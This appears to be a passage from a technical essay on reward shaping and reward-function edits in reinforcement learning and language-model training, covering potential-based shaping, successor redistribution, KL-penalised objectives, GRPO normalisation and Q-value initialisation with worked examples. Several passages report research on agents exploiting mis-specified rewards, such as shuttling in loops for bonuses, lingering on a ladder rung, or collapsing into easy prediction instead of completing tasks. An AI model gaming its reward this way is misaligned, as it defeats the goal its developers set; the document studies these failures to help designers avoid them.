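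The theorem agrees with utility theory when we look at returns instead of single-step rewards. It seems to allow much more because a designer can choose a different potential for every state, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility can accept only a change that multiplies its utility function by a positive number and adds a constant.

If we multiply every reward by a positive number m and then apply shaping, the return of any course of events that begins in s₀ becomes

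G′ = mG − Φ(s₀).

If the potential Φ is the same in every state where the task can begin, potential-based shaping is a positive affine transformation of the return, with −Φ(s₀) as the constant.

The reverse is also true. Suppose an edit changes the return of every possible course of events from G to mG + b. Let F be the new reward minus m times the old one, so that the return from F is b along every course of events. If two courses are identical until they reach some state s and then separate, the return from F must be the same along both from s onwards. This return depends only on s, so we can call it K(s). As in the earlier argument, F(s, a, s′) = K(s) − γK(s′), which is shaping with Φ = −K. K equals b in every initial state, so the potential is the same in all of them.

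If the initial states have different potentials, the edit doesn't affect the agent's behaviour from any of them, but it does change how their expected returns compare. In the original task, a robot can expect a return of 10 if it begins at Midway and 9 if it begins at Start. With a potential of 5 at Midway, the figures are 5 and 9. Someone who used the edited returns to decide where to put the robot would choose Start, which is the worse place.

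### Changing potentials and several agents

A designer may want to revise the potentials during the task. Bahrpeyma reports a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the addition takes the form γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φₖ is the potential at step k. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the same one that was added when it entered. The sum then cancels as before, if the same conditions on bounded potentials and endings hold.

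If the potential credited on entering a state doesn't match the potential deducted on leaving it, looping can become worthwhile again. Suppose the robot always receives credit for entering Midway at a potential of 8, which is worth 7.2, but loses only 5 when it leaves, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. Each round trip then gains 7.2 − 4.5 = 2.7, so shuttling forever is worth about 14.2, while going to Midway and delivering is worth only 11.7.

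When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. A common standard is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. This is because, if the other agents' policies are held fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary task, and shaping doesn't change which of its policies are best. They also extend the second half of the theorem by proving that any other addition can change the equilibria in some game. Grześ's warning about endings applies here too, because a nonzero potential at the end can create an equilibrium that the original game didn't have.

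### Rewarding a state for its prospects

The value function V is a natural choice of potential, since it measures how promising each state is. In the robot's task, the potential is then 9 at Start, 10 at Midway and 0 at the end. The edited rewards are −5 for "short", 0 for "long", 0 for "deliver" and −1.9 for "return". These equal the advantages of the four actions, so the robot can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

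But a designer might add some of V to the reward, which rewards the agent for being in a promising state without penalising it for leaving. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards of the form (1 − β)R + βV, where β is the weight on V. They show that even a small β can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward M. Each time the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. From the stepping stone it can move to the goal or stay indefinitely. After the goal it must return to the waiting state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting.

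With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse. But the stepping stone is one step from the goal, so its value is about 97 higher than that of the waiting state. With β = 0.03, the mixed reward on the stepping stone is about −0.97 + 0.03 × 97 = 1.9, measured relative to the waiting state. Going round through the goal averages only about 1.0 on the same scale, so the agent stays on the stepping stone forever. In this case, any share above about 2% has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share, staying becomes the best policy under the mixed reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

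This can happen even if nobody adds V on purpose. When people compare two examples of behaviour, they often consider where each is heading as well as what it has achieved. Marklund and colleagues analyse a learning method that assumes people judge only the rewards already received. If people also count the value of the state where each example ends, and they compare single steps from the same state, then with enough data the method learns V plus a constant instead of R. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent was trained with a learned reward function to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned function gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

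The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of R and V. They suggest the danger is greatest when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a promising state whose own reward is low.

Learning the advantages instead of V would be safe in principle, because using them as rewards preserves the optimal policies. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and co-authors in which agents did badly in tasks that end when the learned advantages were only approximately right. The robot's task may illustrate one reason. With the exact advantages as rewards, going to Midway and delivering has a return of 0. Suppose the learned rewards for "long" and "deliver" are correct, but errors in the other rewards give a round trip between Start and Midway a return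 even slightly above 0. The robot will then do better by repeating the round trip forever than by delivering.

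## Which further edits are harmless in one environment but not in another?

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about edits that are harmless in every environment. But designers often know which environment their agent will work in, and then an edit only has to be harmless there. This can add edits to the harmless set but never remove any. The added edits may stop being harmless if the environment changes.

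### A bonus for turning back

Suppose we give the parcel robot a reward of 1 for going back from Midway to Start. This isn't shaping, because nothing cancels the bonus when the robot goes round the loop. With γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 8.1 without the bonus, which is 1.9 less than delivering. The bonus raises this to 9.1, so the robot still delivers. Any bonus below 1.9 leaves the best action in both states unchanged.

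The limit depends on the discount factor. If the robot turns back once and then delivers, it gets the bonus plus 10γ², so the bonus has to be smaller than 10(1 − γ²), which is only about 0.2 when γ = 0.99. With a bonus of 1, a robot at Midway can then get a return of about 50 by collecting the bonus on every second step forever, compared with 10 for delivering, so it never delivers.

### Moving reward between the outcomes of an action

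When an action has several possible outcomes, only the average reward matters to an agent that maximises expected return. Suppose the robot can leave a parcel in a locker for a reward of 6, or ring the bell of a flat for a reward of 5. Ana and Ben share the flat and are equally likely to answer. If we add 2 when Ana answers and subtract 2 when Ben does, the rewards become 7 and 3. The average is still 5, so the robot still uses the locker.

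Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, or successor redistribution in the terms used here. An edit from R₁ to R₂ is a successor redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) = expected value of R₁(s, a, s′),

where the average is over the possible next states s′. The outcomes need not be equally likely. If Ana answered three times as often as Ben, adding 1 to the reward for Ana would mean subtracting 3 from the reward for Ben.

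Successor redistribution leaves every action value Q exactly as it was, and no other edit does. To see why, rearrange the definition of Q:

expected value of R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of V(s′).

The state values V follow from Q and the policy, so the right-hand side depends only on Q. We can therefore work out the expected rewards from Q. The expected rewards also determine Q, so any edit that preserves one preserves the other.

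However, individual returns do change. The flat now gives 7 or 3 instead of always giving 5, which a risk-averse agent would consider a loss.

Now suppose Ana starts working from home and answers nine times out of ten. The edit no longer averages to zero. It adds 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 to the expected reward for ringing the bell, raising it to 6.6, so the robot stops using the locker. With the original rewards it would have kept using the locker, because ringing the bell earned 5 whoever answered.

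### Transitions that never happen

Successor redistribution lets us change the reward for an outcome with probability 0 as much as we like, because that outcome contributes nothing to the average. For example, if a third flatmate has moved out and the robot can't hand them the parcel, we could set the reward for doing so to a million.

Other transitions are possible, but only from a state the agent can never reach from where it starts. Skalse and colleagues call these unreachable. Changing their rewards can't affect anything that happens, but it can change which action is best in the unreachable state. The edit is therefore harmless only if we care about the agent's actual behaviour and not about its policy in every state.

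States that the agent could reach but chooses to avoid need more care. With γ = 0.3, delivering is worth only 3 at Start, so the robot takes "short" for 4 and never visits Midway. If we raise the reward for delivery from 10 to 100, going to Midway becomes worth 30 and the robot takes "long" instead. But if we also subtract 30 from the reward for taking "long", that action is worth 0 and the robot keeps to "short". We can change rewards off the agent's usual path almost freely, as long as we offset any added incentive to leave the path by lowering the reward for the steps that leave it.

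### All the edits that keep the best actions

Skalse and colleagues also found a condition that covers every edit that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given environment. They call an edit from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if we can assign each state a number Ψ(s) such that, for every state s and action a,

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

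Here Ψ is the value function of the edited task. We can give the states any new values, then choose rewards so that the old best actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by whatever amounts we choose.

For example, let γ be 0.9 again and choose new values of 2 for Start and −3 for Midway, with 0 for the end of the task. The reward for "deliver" must then be −3. The reward for "long" must be 4.7, because 4.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 2. The other two rewards only have to be low enough.

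| State | Action | Old reward | New reward | New Q | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Start | long | 0 | 4.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Midway | deliver | 10 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Midway | return | 0 | −5 | −3.2 | −3 |

The robot now loses 3 for delivering a parcel, and yet "long" followed by "deliver" is still its best policy.

The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one optimal action. The condition therefore makes Ψ(s) the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman equation of the edited task, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Ψ must be the new value function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions after the edit, and by definition they were also the optimal actions before it. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal actions in every state, the value function of the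 second meets the condition for Ψ.

Without the words "exactly when", we could set every reward and every Ψ to 0. The old best policy would still be optimal, but so would every other policy.

The bonus for turning back is a simple case of this type of edit. It leaves the values of Start and Midway at 9 and 10, and reduces the shortfall of "return" from 1.9 to 0.9. Shaping instead changes the values of the states and leaves the shortfalls unchanged.

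### Sorting reward functions into groups

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what we want to preserve, such as Q or the set of optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues group together all reward functions that give the same result for whatever we want to preserve, and call this grouping the invariance partition. An edit is harmless if it keeps the reward function in the same group.

The table includes two kinds of agent that choose actions partly at random. A Boltzmann policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A maximum-entropy policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The last three rows are about complete sequences of events that start from one of the task's possible starting states. "Yes" means every edit of that type preserves the item, and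 "no" means some don't.

| What we want to preserve | Shaping | Successor redistribution | Multiplying by a positive number | Any optimality-preserving edit | Changing unreachable transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy comparisons of courses of events | if all starts have the same potential | no | no | no | yes |
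| Error-free comparisons of courses of events | if all starts have the same potential | no | yes | no | yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of courses of events | if all starts have the same potential | no | yes | no | yes |

Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than 1 makes a Boltzmann policy less random. With β = 1, the parcel robot at Midway delivers about 87% of the time, and doubling the rewards raises this to about 98%.

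Successor redistribution fails in the last three rows because those rows involve the returns of particular courses of events. Before the edit, a delivery to Ana is as good as one to Ben, and afterwards it is better by 4. Error-free comparisons depend only on the order of the returns, so they may also survive some edits that change preferences over lotteries. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly which edits these are.

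If people's noisy comparisons can include fragments of behaviour, hardly any edits are harmless. Suppose someone compares a single step with no step, which has a return of 0, and makes mistakes in the pattern described earlier. If they prefer the step with probability p, its reward must be ln(p/(1 − p)). With unlimited comparisons, we could recover the reward of every possible transition this way, so the only harmless edits would be to the rewards of impossible transitions.

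The partitions are useful for reward learning, where people infer a reward function from data. They can't use the data to distinguish between reward functions that would have produced the same data, but this is harmless if those functions also agree on whatever they plan to compute. For instance, a Boltzmann agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine its exact rewards, but it is enough to find the optimal policies in the same environment.

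Two sources of data can also each rule out reward functions that the other can't. We can learn from the returns of complete deliveries, but not from the Q-function, that the robot gets 7 from Ana and 3 from Ben. If the robot always begins at Start, we need the Q-function rather than those returns to detect a potential at Midway. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves fewer candidate reward functions than either one alone.

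### Ranking all policies alike

So far we have only required an edit to keep the best policies the best, but we could also require it to preserve the order of all the others. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that if the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number and successor redistribution.

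The proof resembles the one for utility functions. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the expected rewards of all state-action pairs, where each weight is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state. As the policy's probabilities vary, the weights vary smoothly and fill a region without gaps. Two weighted sums can rank all the points in such a region the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Multiplying the rewards can produce any such multiple, and shaping them can produce any constant. Skalse and Abate then show, by counting dimensions, that the only edits that leave every policy's expected return the same are successor redistribution and shaping with an average potential of 0 at the start.

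The bonus for turning back fails this stricter test, even with γ = 0.9. Without the bonus, shuttling forever has a return of 0 from Start, and "short" has a return of 4. With the bonus of 1, shuttling has a return of about 4.7, which is higher than that of "short". A robot that never learned how to deliver would then get a higher return by shuttling forever than by finishing the task the short way.

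A bonus of 0.5 for turning back doesn't change the order of the policies that always pick the same action in the same state. But it can change the order once policies may choose at random. If a robot always takes "long" and then delivers only one time in ten, turning back otherwise, the bonus raises its return from 3.3 to 4.8, above the 4 for "short". The theorem implies that any bonus for turning back, however small, changes the order of some pair of policies.

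The same task shows how much stricter the ranking test is. At Start, the best action can be "short", "long" or both, and the same three possibilities exist at Midway. Reward functions therefore fall into nine groups by their optimal policies, but the number of possible rankings is infinite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

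Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, because the learning algorithms people use in practice often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### When the environment changes

In the example of the flat, a change in who answers the door added 1.6 to the value of ringing the bell. Nothing is special about 1.6. Let x be the reward when Ana answers and y the reward when Ben does. The edit is harmless at even odds if

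0.5x + 0.5y = 5.

Suppose we want the flat to be worth 100 once Ana answers nine times out of ten:

0.9x + 0.1y = 100.

These equations have the solution x = 123.75 and y = −113.75. We could replace 100 with any other number, including a negative one, and still find a solution.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. For any reward function, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target rewards for the state-action pairs, there is a successor redistribution that is harmless under the old probabilities but makes the average rewards under the new ones equal the targets wherever the two sets of probabilities differ. As in the example, each such state-action pair gives two equations, which can't conflict because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

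Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a robot on a slippery grid that wraps round at the edges. When the robot tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way. Here are two reward functions with the property they describe:

| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
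|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right has an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left averages −1 and trying to go up or down averages 0, so replacing one function with the other changes nothing. If the floor dries and the robot always moves straight, the first function makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

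This is a serious problem for anyone who learns a reward function in a simulation and uses it in the real world. Optimal and Boltzmann behaviour both depend on the rewards only through Q, so neither can reveal which of the two functions an agent had on the slippery floor. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a small change in the environment to do only limited damage, but in 2024 they proved that there is no such guarantee. However small the change, some pairs of reward functions that rank policies the same way before it will rank them in almost opposite orders afterwards.

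But a small change has such an effect only if the rewards are enormous. If Ana answers 51% of the time instead of 50%, the edit of +2 and −2 adds only 0.04 to the value of ringing the bell. To make the flat worth 100, we would need rewards of 4,755 for Ana and −4,745 for Ben. The theorems allow rewards of any size, but a designer who knows that the rewards lie between −10 and 10 can limit the damage.

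Some edits are harmless whatever the transition probabilities are, even though they are neither shaping nor multiplication. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can earn rewards for only one action in one state. It gets 1 if it stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state. Swapping the two rewards never changes the ranking of policies, because the swap multiplies the action's average reward by some positive number and there are no other rewards to compare it with. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which requires an edit to be safe for every original reward function.

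Shaping can also change the robot's choice if the discount factors don't match. Suppose we give Midway a potential of 5 and calculate the shaping rewards with γ = 0.9, but the robot uses γ = 0.3. It gains 4.5 when it arrives at Midway and loses 5 a step later, which it discounts to 1.5. The edit therefore raises the value of "long" by 3, from 3 to 6, and the robot switches from "short", which is worth 4, to "long". Skalse and Abate show that this can happen with any mismatch between discount factors, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

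Changing the task's starting states is safe by comparison. If two reward functions rank policies the same way from one set of starting states, they also rank them the same way from any other set, as long as every state remains reachable.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

Successor redistribution requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the robot had to get the same reward for ringing the bell no matter who answered, we couldn't move any reward from Ben to Ana. Skalse and colleagues note that successor redistribution then disappears, and their result about changed probabilities no longer applies.

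Whether the reward depends on the next state usually doesn't matter when people design a task, because they can add states to represent the outcomes. But when they learn a reward function from data, assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state is a claim about the agent they are observing, and it may be false.

Even if the claim is true, some edits remain that are harmless only under particular probabilities. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping can be averaged over the possible next states:

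R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ × expected value of Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward depends only on the state and the action, but it includes an average that depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and their potentials are 10 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the averaged shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for the action. If the probabilities change so that the action leads to the state with potential 10 nine times out of ten, the addition should be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The reward function still adds only 4.5, so the agent undervalues the action by 3.6.

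## Do harmless edits stay harmless when the agent is still learning?

The guarantees so far cover the best policy or the ranking of all policies, but not what an agent does while it is still learning. Designers usually stop training before the agent reaches the best policy, and many training methods are not designed to maximise expected return. In either case, an edit that makes no difference to a perfect optimiser can change the resulting agent.

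### Agents that choose partly at random

A Boltzmann policy chooses partly at random, and its inverse temperature sets how strongly it favours the better actions. At Start, the parcel robot's "short" has an advantage of −5 and "long" has 0. With an inverse temperature of 1, the chance of "long" is

1/(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 99.3%.

If we divide every reward by ten, the advantage of "short" becomes −0.5, and the chance of "long" falls to 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. At Midway, the chance of delivering falls from 87% to 55%. Measured in the original rewards, the robot's expected return from Start drops from about 8.7 to 5.9, although the best policy is still "long" followed by "deliver".

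Dividing the rewards by ten has the same effect here as dividing the inverse temperature by ten. Shaping has no effect, because it leaves every advantage unchanged. But the bonus of 1 for turning back, which didn't change the best action anywhere, lowers the chance of delivering from 87% to 71%.

### Language models with a penalty for change

Developers often train language models on rewards from a second model, the reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of answers. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the answers varied and close to the kind that the reward model can judge accurately. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise

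expected value of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π gives the new model's probabilities and π_ref gives the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers drawn from π. It is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The letter β now stands for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means that the rewards have less influence.

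Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the best policy. Let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

If we put this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

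The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy.

Multiplying every reward by m is the same as dividing the penalty weight β by m, since exp(mr/β) = exp(r/(β/m)). Adding a constant c to the reward for every answer to a prompt multiplies each term and Z by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. The constant can differ between prompts, just as shaping can give each starting state a different potential.

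Suppose a customer asks a delivery company's chatbot where a parcel is. The reference model gives a vague answer 80% of the time and a precise one 20% of the time, and β is 0.5.

| Edit | Reward for vague answer | Reward for precise answer | Chance of precise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 65% |
| Double | 0 | 2 | 93% |
| Divide by ten | 0 | 0.1 | 23% |
| Add 3 to both | 3 | 4 | 65% |
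| Add 1 to the vague answer only | 1 | 1 | 20% |

As β shrinks towards 0, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows for image generators. The theorems about optimal policies describe this limit. When β is above 0, the scale of the rewards matters.

Shaping remains harmless when the model takes many steps. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the best policy for that case as π_ref × exp(A/β), where A is an advantage that also counts future penalties. Shaping lowers a state's value and the values of all its actions by the same potential, so A doesn't change.

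All this describes the best policy for the penalised objective, but a real model may be unable to represent that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. With a small β, the ideal model would give almost only valid answers while keeping the reference model's variety among them. If the network can't do this exactly, it can get closer to its objective by repeating a few valid answers. Enlarging the rewards is the same as lowering β, so it could make a model's answers less varied. This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

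Two training methods with the same ideal policy can also produce different models. Suppose developers replace the reference model with the current model after each round of training. After k rounds, the ideal policy is π_ref × exp(kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. Keeping the original reference model and using a weight of β/k gives the same ideal policy. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the two methods reached similar reward model scores, but replacing the reference model led to significantly higher true reward.

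### What normalisation removes

Training software often rescales rewards or advantages, which can undo some edits before they have any effect. Two common training algorithms rescale them differently, but both estimate an advantage for each answer and make answers with a positive advantage more likely.

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a second network called the critic predicts the reward, and the advantage measures how far the result exceeds the prediction. The software then commonly rescales the advantages across a batch of different prompts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes

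Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do rewards of 5, 5, 8 and 8. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that this calculation removes any shift and any positive scaling of the rewards, even when these differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling the rewards would change the balance between reward and KL penalty in the objective above, but it doesn't in GRPO, which applies the penalty separately.

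With PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward and train on the total. Normalising the total can't undo a doubling of the rewards, because the rewards are twice as large relative to the penalty. Rescaling across a batch also can't undo the effect of multiplying the rewards for just one prompt. A constant added to one prompt's rewards cancels only once the critic has learned to predict it.

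Neither algorithm cancels the effect of an edit that changes the relative weight of two parts of the reward. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), developers tripled the weight of one part when training models to use software tools in several languages. PPO's final score for using the right language fell from 72.6 to 50.8, while GRPO's rose from 74.0 to 77.7. The paper suggests that PPO's rescaling across different prompts worked badly with this part of the reward.

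If GRPO samples only two answers per prompt, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Any edit that preserves the order of the rewards is therefore harmless, including the square roots that changed the delivery robot's decision earlier. But the algorithm no longer maximises expected reward. Suppose the shortcut has a 45% chance of a quick delivery worth 10 and otherwise gives 0, while the main road always gives 4. The shortcut has a higher expected reward, 4.5, but the road gives the higher reward in 55% of comparisons, so GRPO with groups of two would train the robot to take the road.

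With larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation is a reward edit, because it multiplies the rewards for different prompts by different numbers. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyse this for answers that are either right or wrong. If p is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05. A small gain in accuracy therefore counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model answers correctly 5% of the time as on one it answers correctly half the time.

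A model that could answer every prompt perfectly would do so under either objective. But a model with limited ability or training time may have to improve on some prompts at the expense of others, and then the division matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, subtracts the mean but skips the division. On a set of about 216,000 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems provide 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

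The division can still help. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that it improved training on mathematics problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model gave noisy scores, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

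### Tiny edits that become large

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt and all of them fail. The rewards are all 0, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If an edit adds 0.01 to one answer's reward, that answer's advantage becomes 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. A correct answer with a reward of 1 would produce the same advantages. Making the edit smaller doesn't change them, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the edit.

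The difference can be accidental. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that training failed because GRPO enlarged negligible sampling errors in rewards that should have been identical. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation solved the problem.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) reports a more dramatic failure, caused by an edit that closely resembled shaping. Language models had to complete household tasks in a text-based environment, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and received 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole run. Yet with the standard normalisation, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly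 but completing almost no tasks. Wang's explanation is that when every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed only in these small rewards, so training pushed the models towards situations that were easy to predict.

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 did not. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the final success rate was 1.0% with the division and 51.6% without it, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction rewards. Even without the division, the prediction rewards had no apparent benefit, since removing them as well gave 52.6%.

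This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, which requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state. Here the potential depended on the model's own predictions. The software also normalised the rewards of individual steps together, so it didn't help that they nearly cancelled over a whole run. If GRPO compares the discounted returns of whole runs from the same state, exact shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to all of them, and subtracting the mean removes it.

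Normalised potential differences can still be useful without the guarantee. In *PGPO* (2026), Zheng, Sun and colleagues use the results of several runs to estimate how promising each state is, then use the differences between these estimates to identify useful actions in failed runs. They report strong results in the same household environment, but don't claim their method leaves the best policy unchanged.

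### How the spread of rewards affects learning speed

An edit may leave the ranking of answers intact and still make training very slow. A training algorithm that works from small samples needs differences in reward between the answers the model already gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c².

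They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward at the start of training. If we divide all rewards by ten, V falls by a factor of 100, so this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6, other things being equal. Without a KL penalty, we could compensate by making each update ten times larger. But no single multiplier can correct an edit that shrinks some differences in reward more than others.

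To test this, Razin and colleagues took a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth and made an edited version that ranked all answers in the same order but with scores closer together. They also trained five less accurate reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of answers from a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. On a common scale, the edited version's rewards had a variance of 0.111, while the other five ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The language model improved significantly more slowly with the edited version, despite its perfect accuracy, than with the less accurate reward models.

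The advantage of an inaccurate reward model may not last. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall as the language model exploits the reward model's errors. The squeezed rewards would do no harm if, instead of training the language model, one generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, because only the order of the rewards affects that choice.

### Shaping as a first guess

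For some learning algorithms, we can say exactly what shaping does during training. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q for each action in each state. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its initial estimates is higher by the potential Φ(s) of the state.

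For the first learner, the quantity in square brackets is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the second learner, every estimate is still higher by the potential of its state, so the quantity is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for all actions in s′, so we can take it out of the maximum. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between the estimates stays at Φ(s) after every update.

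Suppose Midway has a potential of 5, all other potentials are 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first robot's estimates begin at 0. When it goes to Midway, it gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and raises its estimate for "long" to 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The second robot gets no reward for this step, but its estimates at Midway begin at 5, so it also raises its estimate for "long" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

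The two learners must have the same experiences, learning rate and discount factor. They will also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates for the actions in a state. This is true of policies that always pick the action with the highest estimate, policies that do so with occasional random choices, and Boltzmann policies. Wiewiora extends the result to other algorithms that learn in a similar way, but the proof relies on a separate table entry for each state and action. A neural network's estimates for different states can affect one another, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

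The equivalence shows how shaping can help or hinder learning. High initial estimates encourage a learner to try actions until it finds that they are worse than expected. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal in a deterministic environment, high initial estimates keep the search time at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too low, it can grow exponentially. A badly chosen potential can therefore make learning impractically slow without changing the best policy.

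In a task that never ends, this also applies to adding a constant to every reward. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 has the same effect as lowering all initial estimates by 10. For a learner that usually picks the action it estimates to be best but occasionally picks at random, multiplying all rewards by m has the same effect as dividing the initial estimates by m, so it makes no difference if they all start at 0.

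More recent designs use a language model to choose the potentials. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) used a three-state task to test deliberately bad potentials up to 20 times as large as the ordinary rewards. The best policy stayed the same, as the theorem guarantees. They leave open whether the method speeds up learning.

### An experiment with walls and lava

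*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, November 2026) reports an experiment on how shaping affects a PPO agent during training. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal within 324 steps, and a barrier with a single gap blocked the way. The barrier was a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, where stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. The agent had no memory and could see only a 7×7 or 5×5 area.

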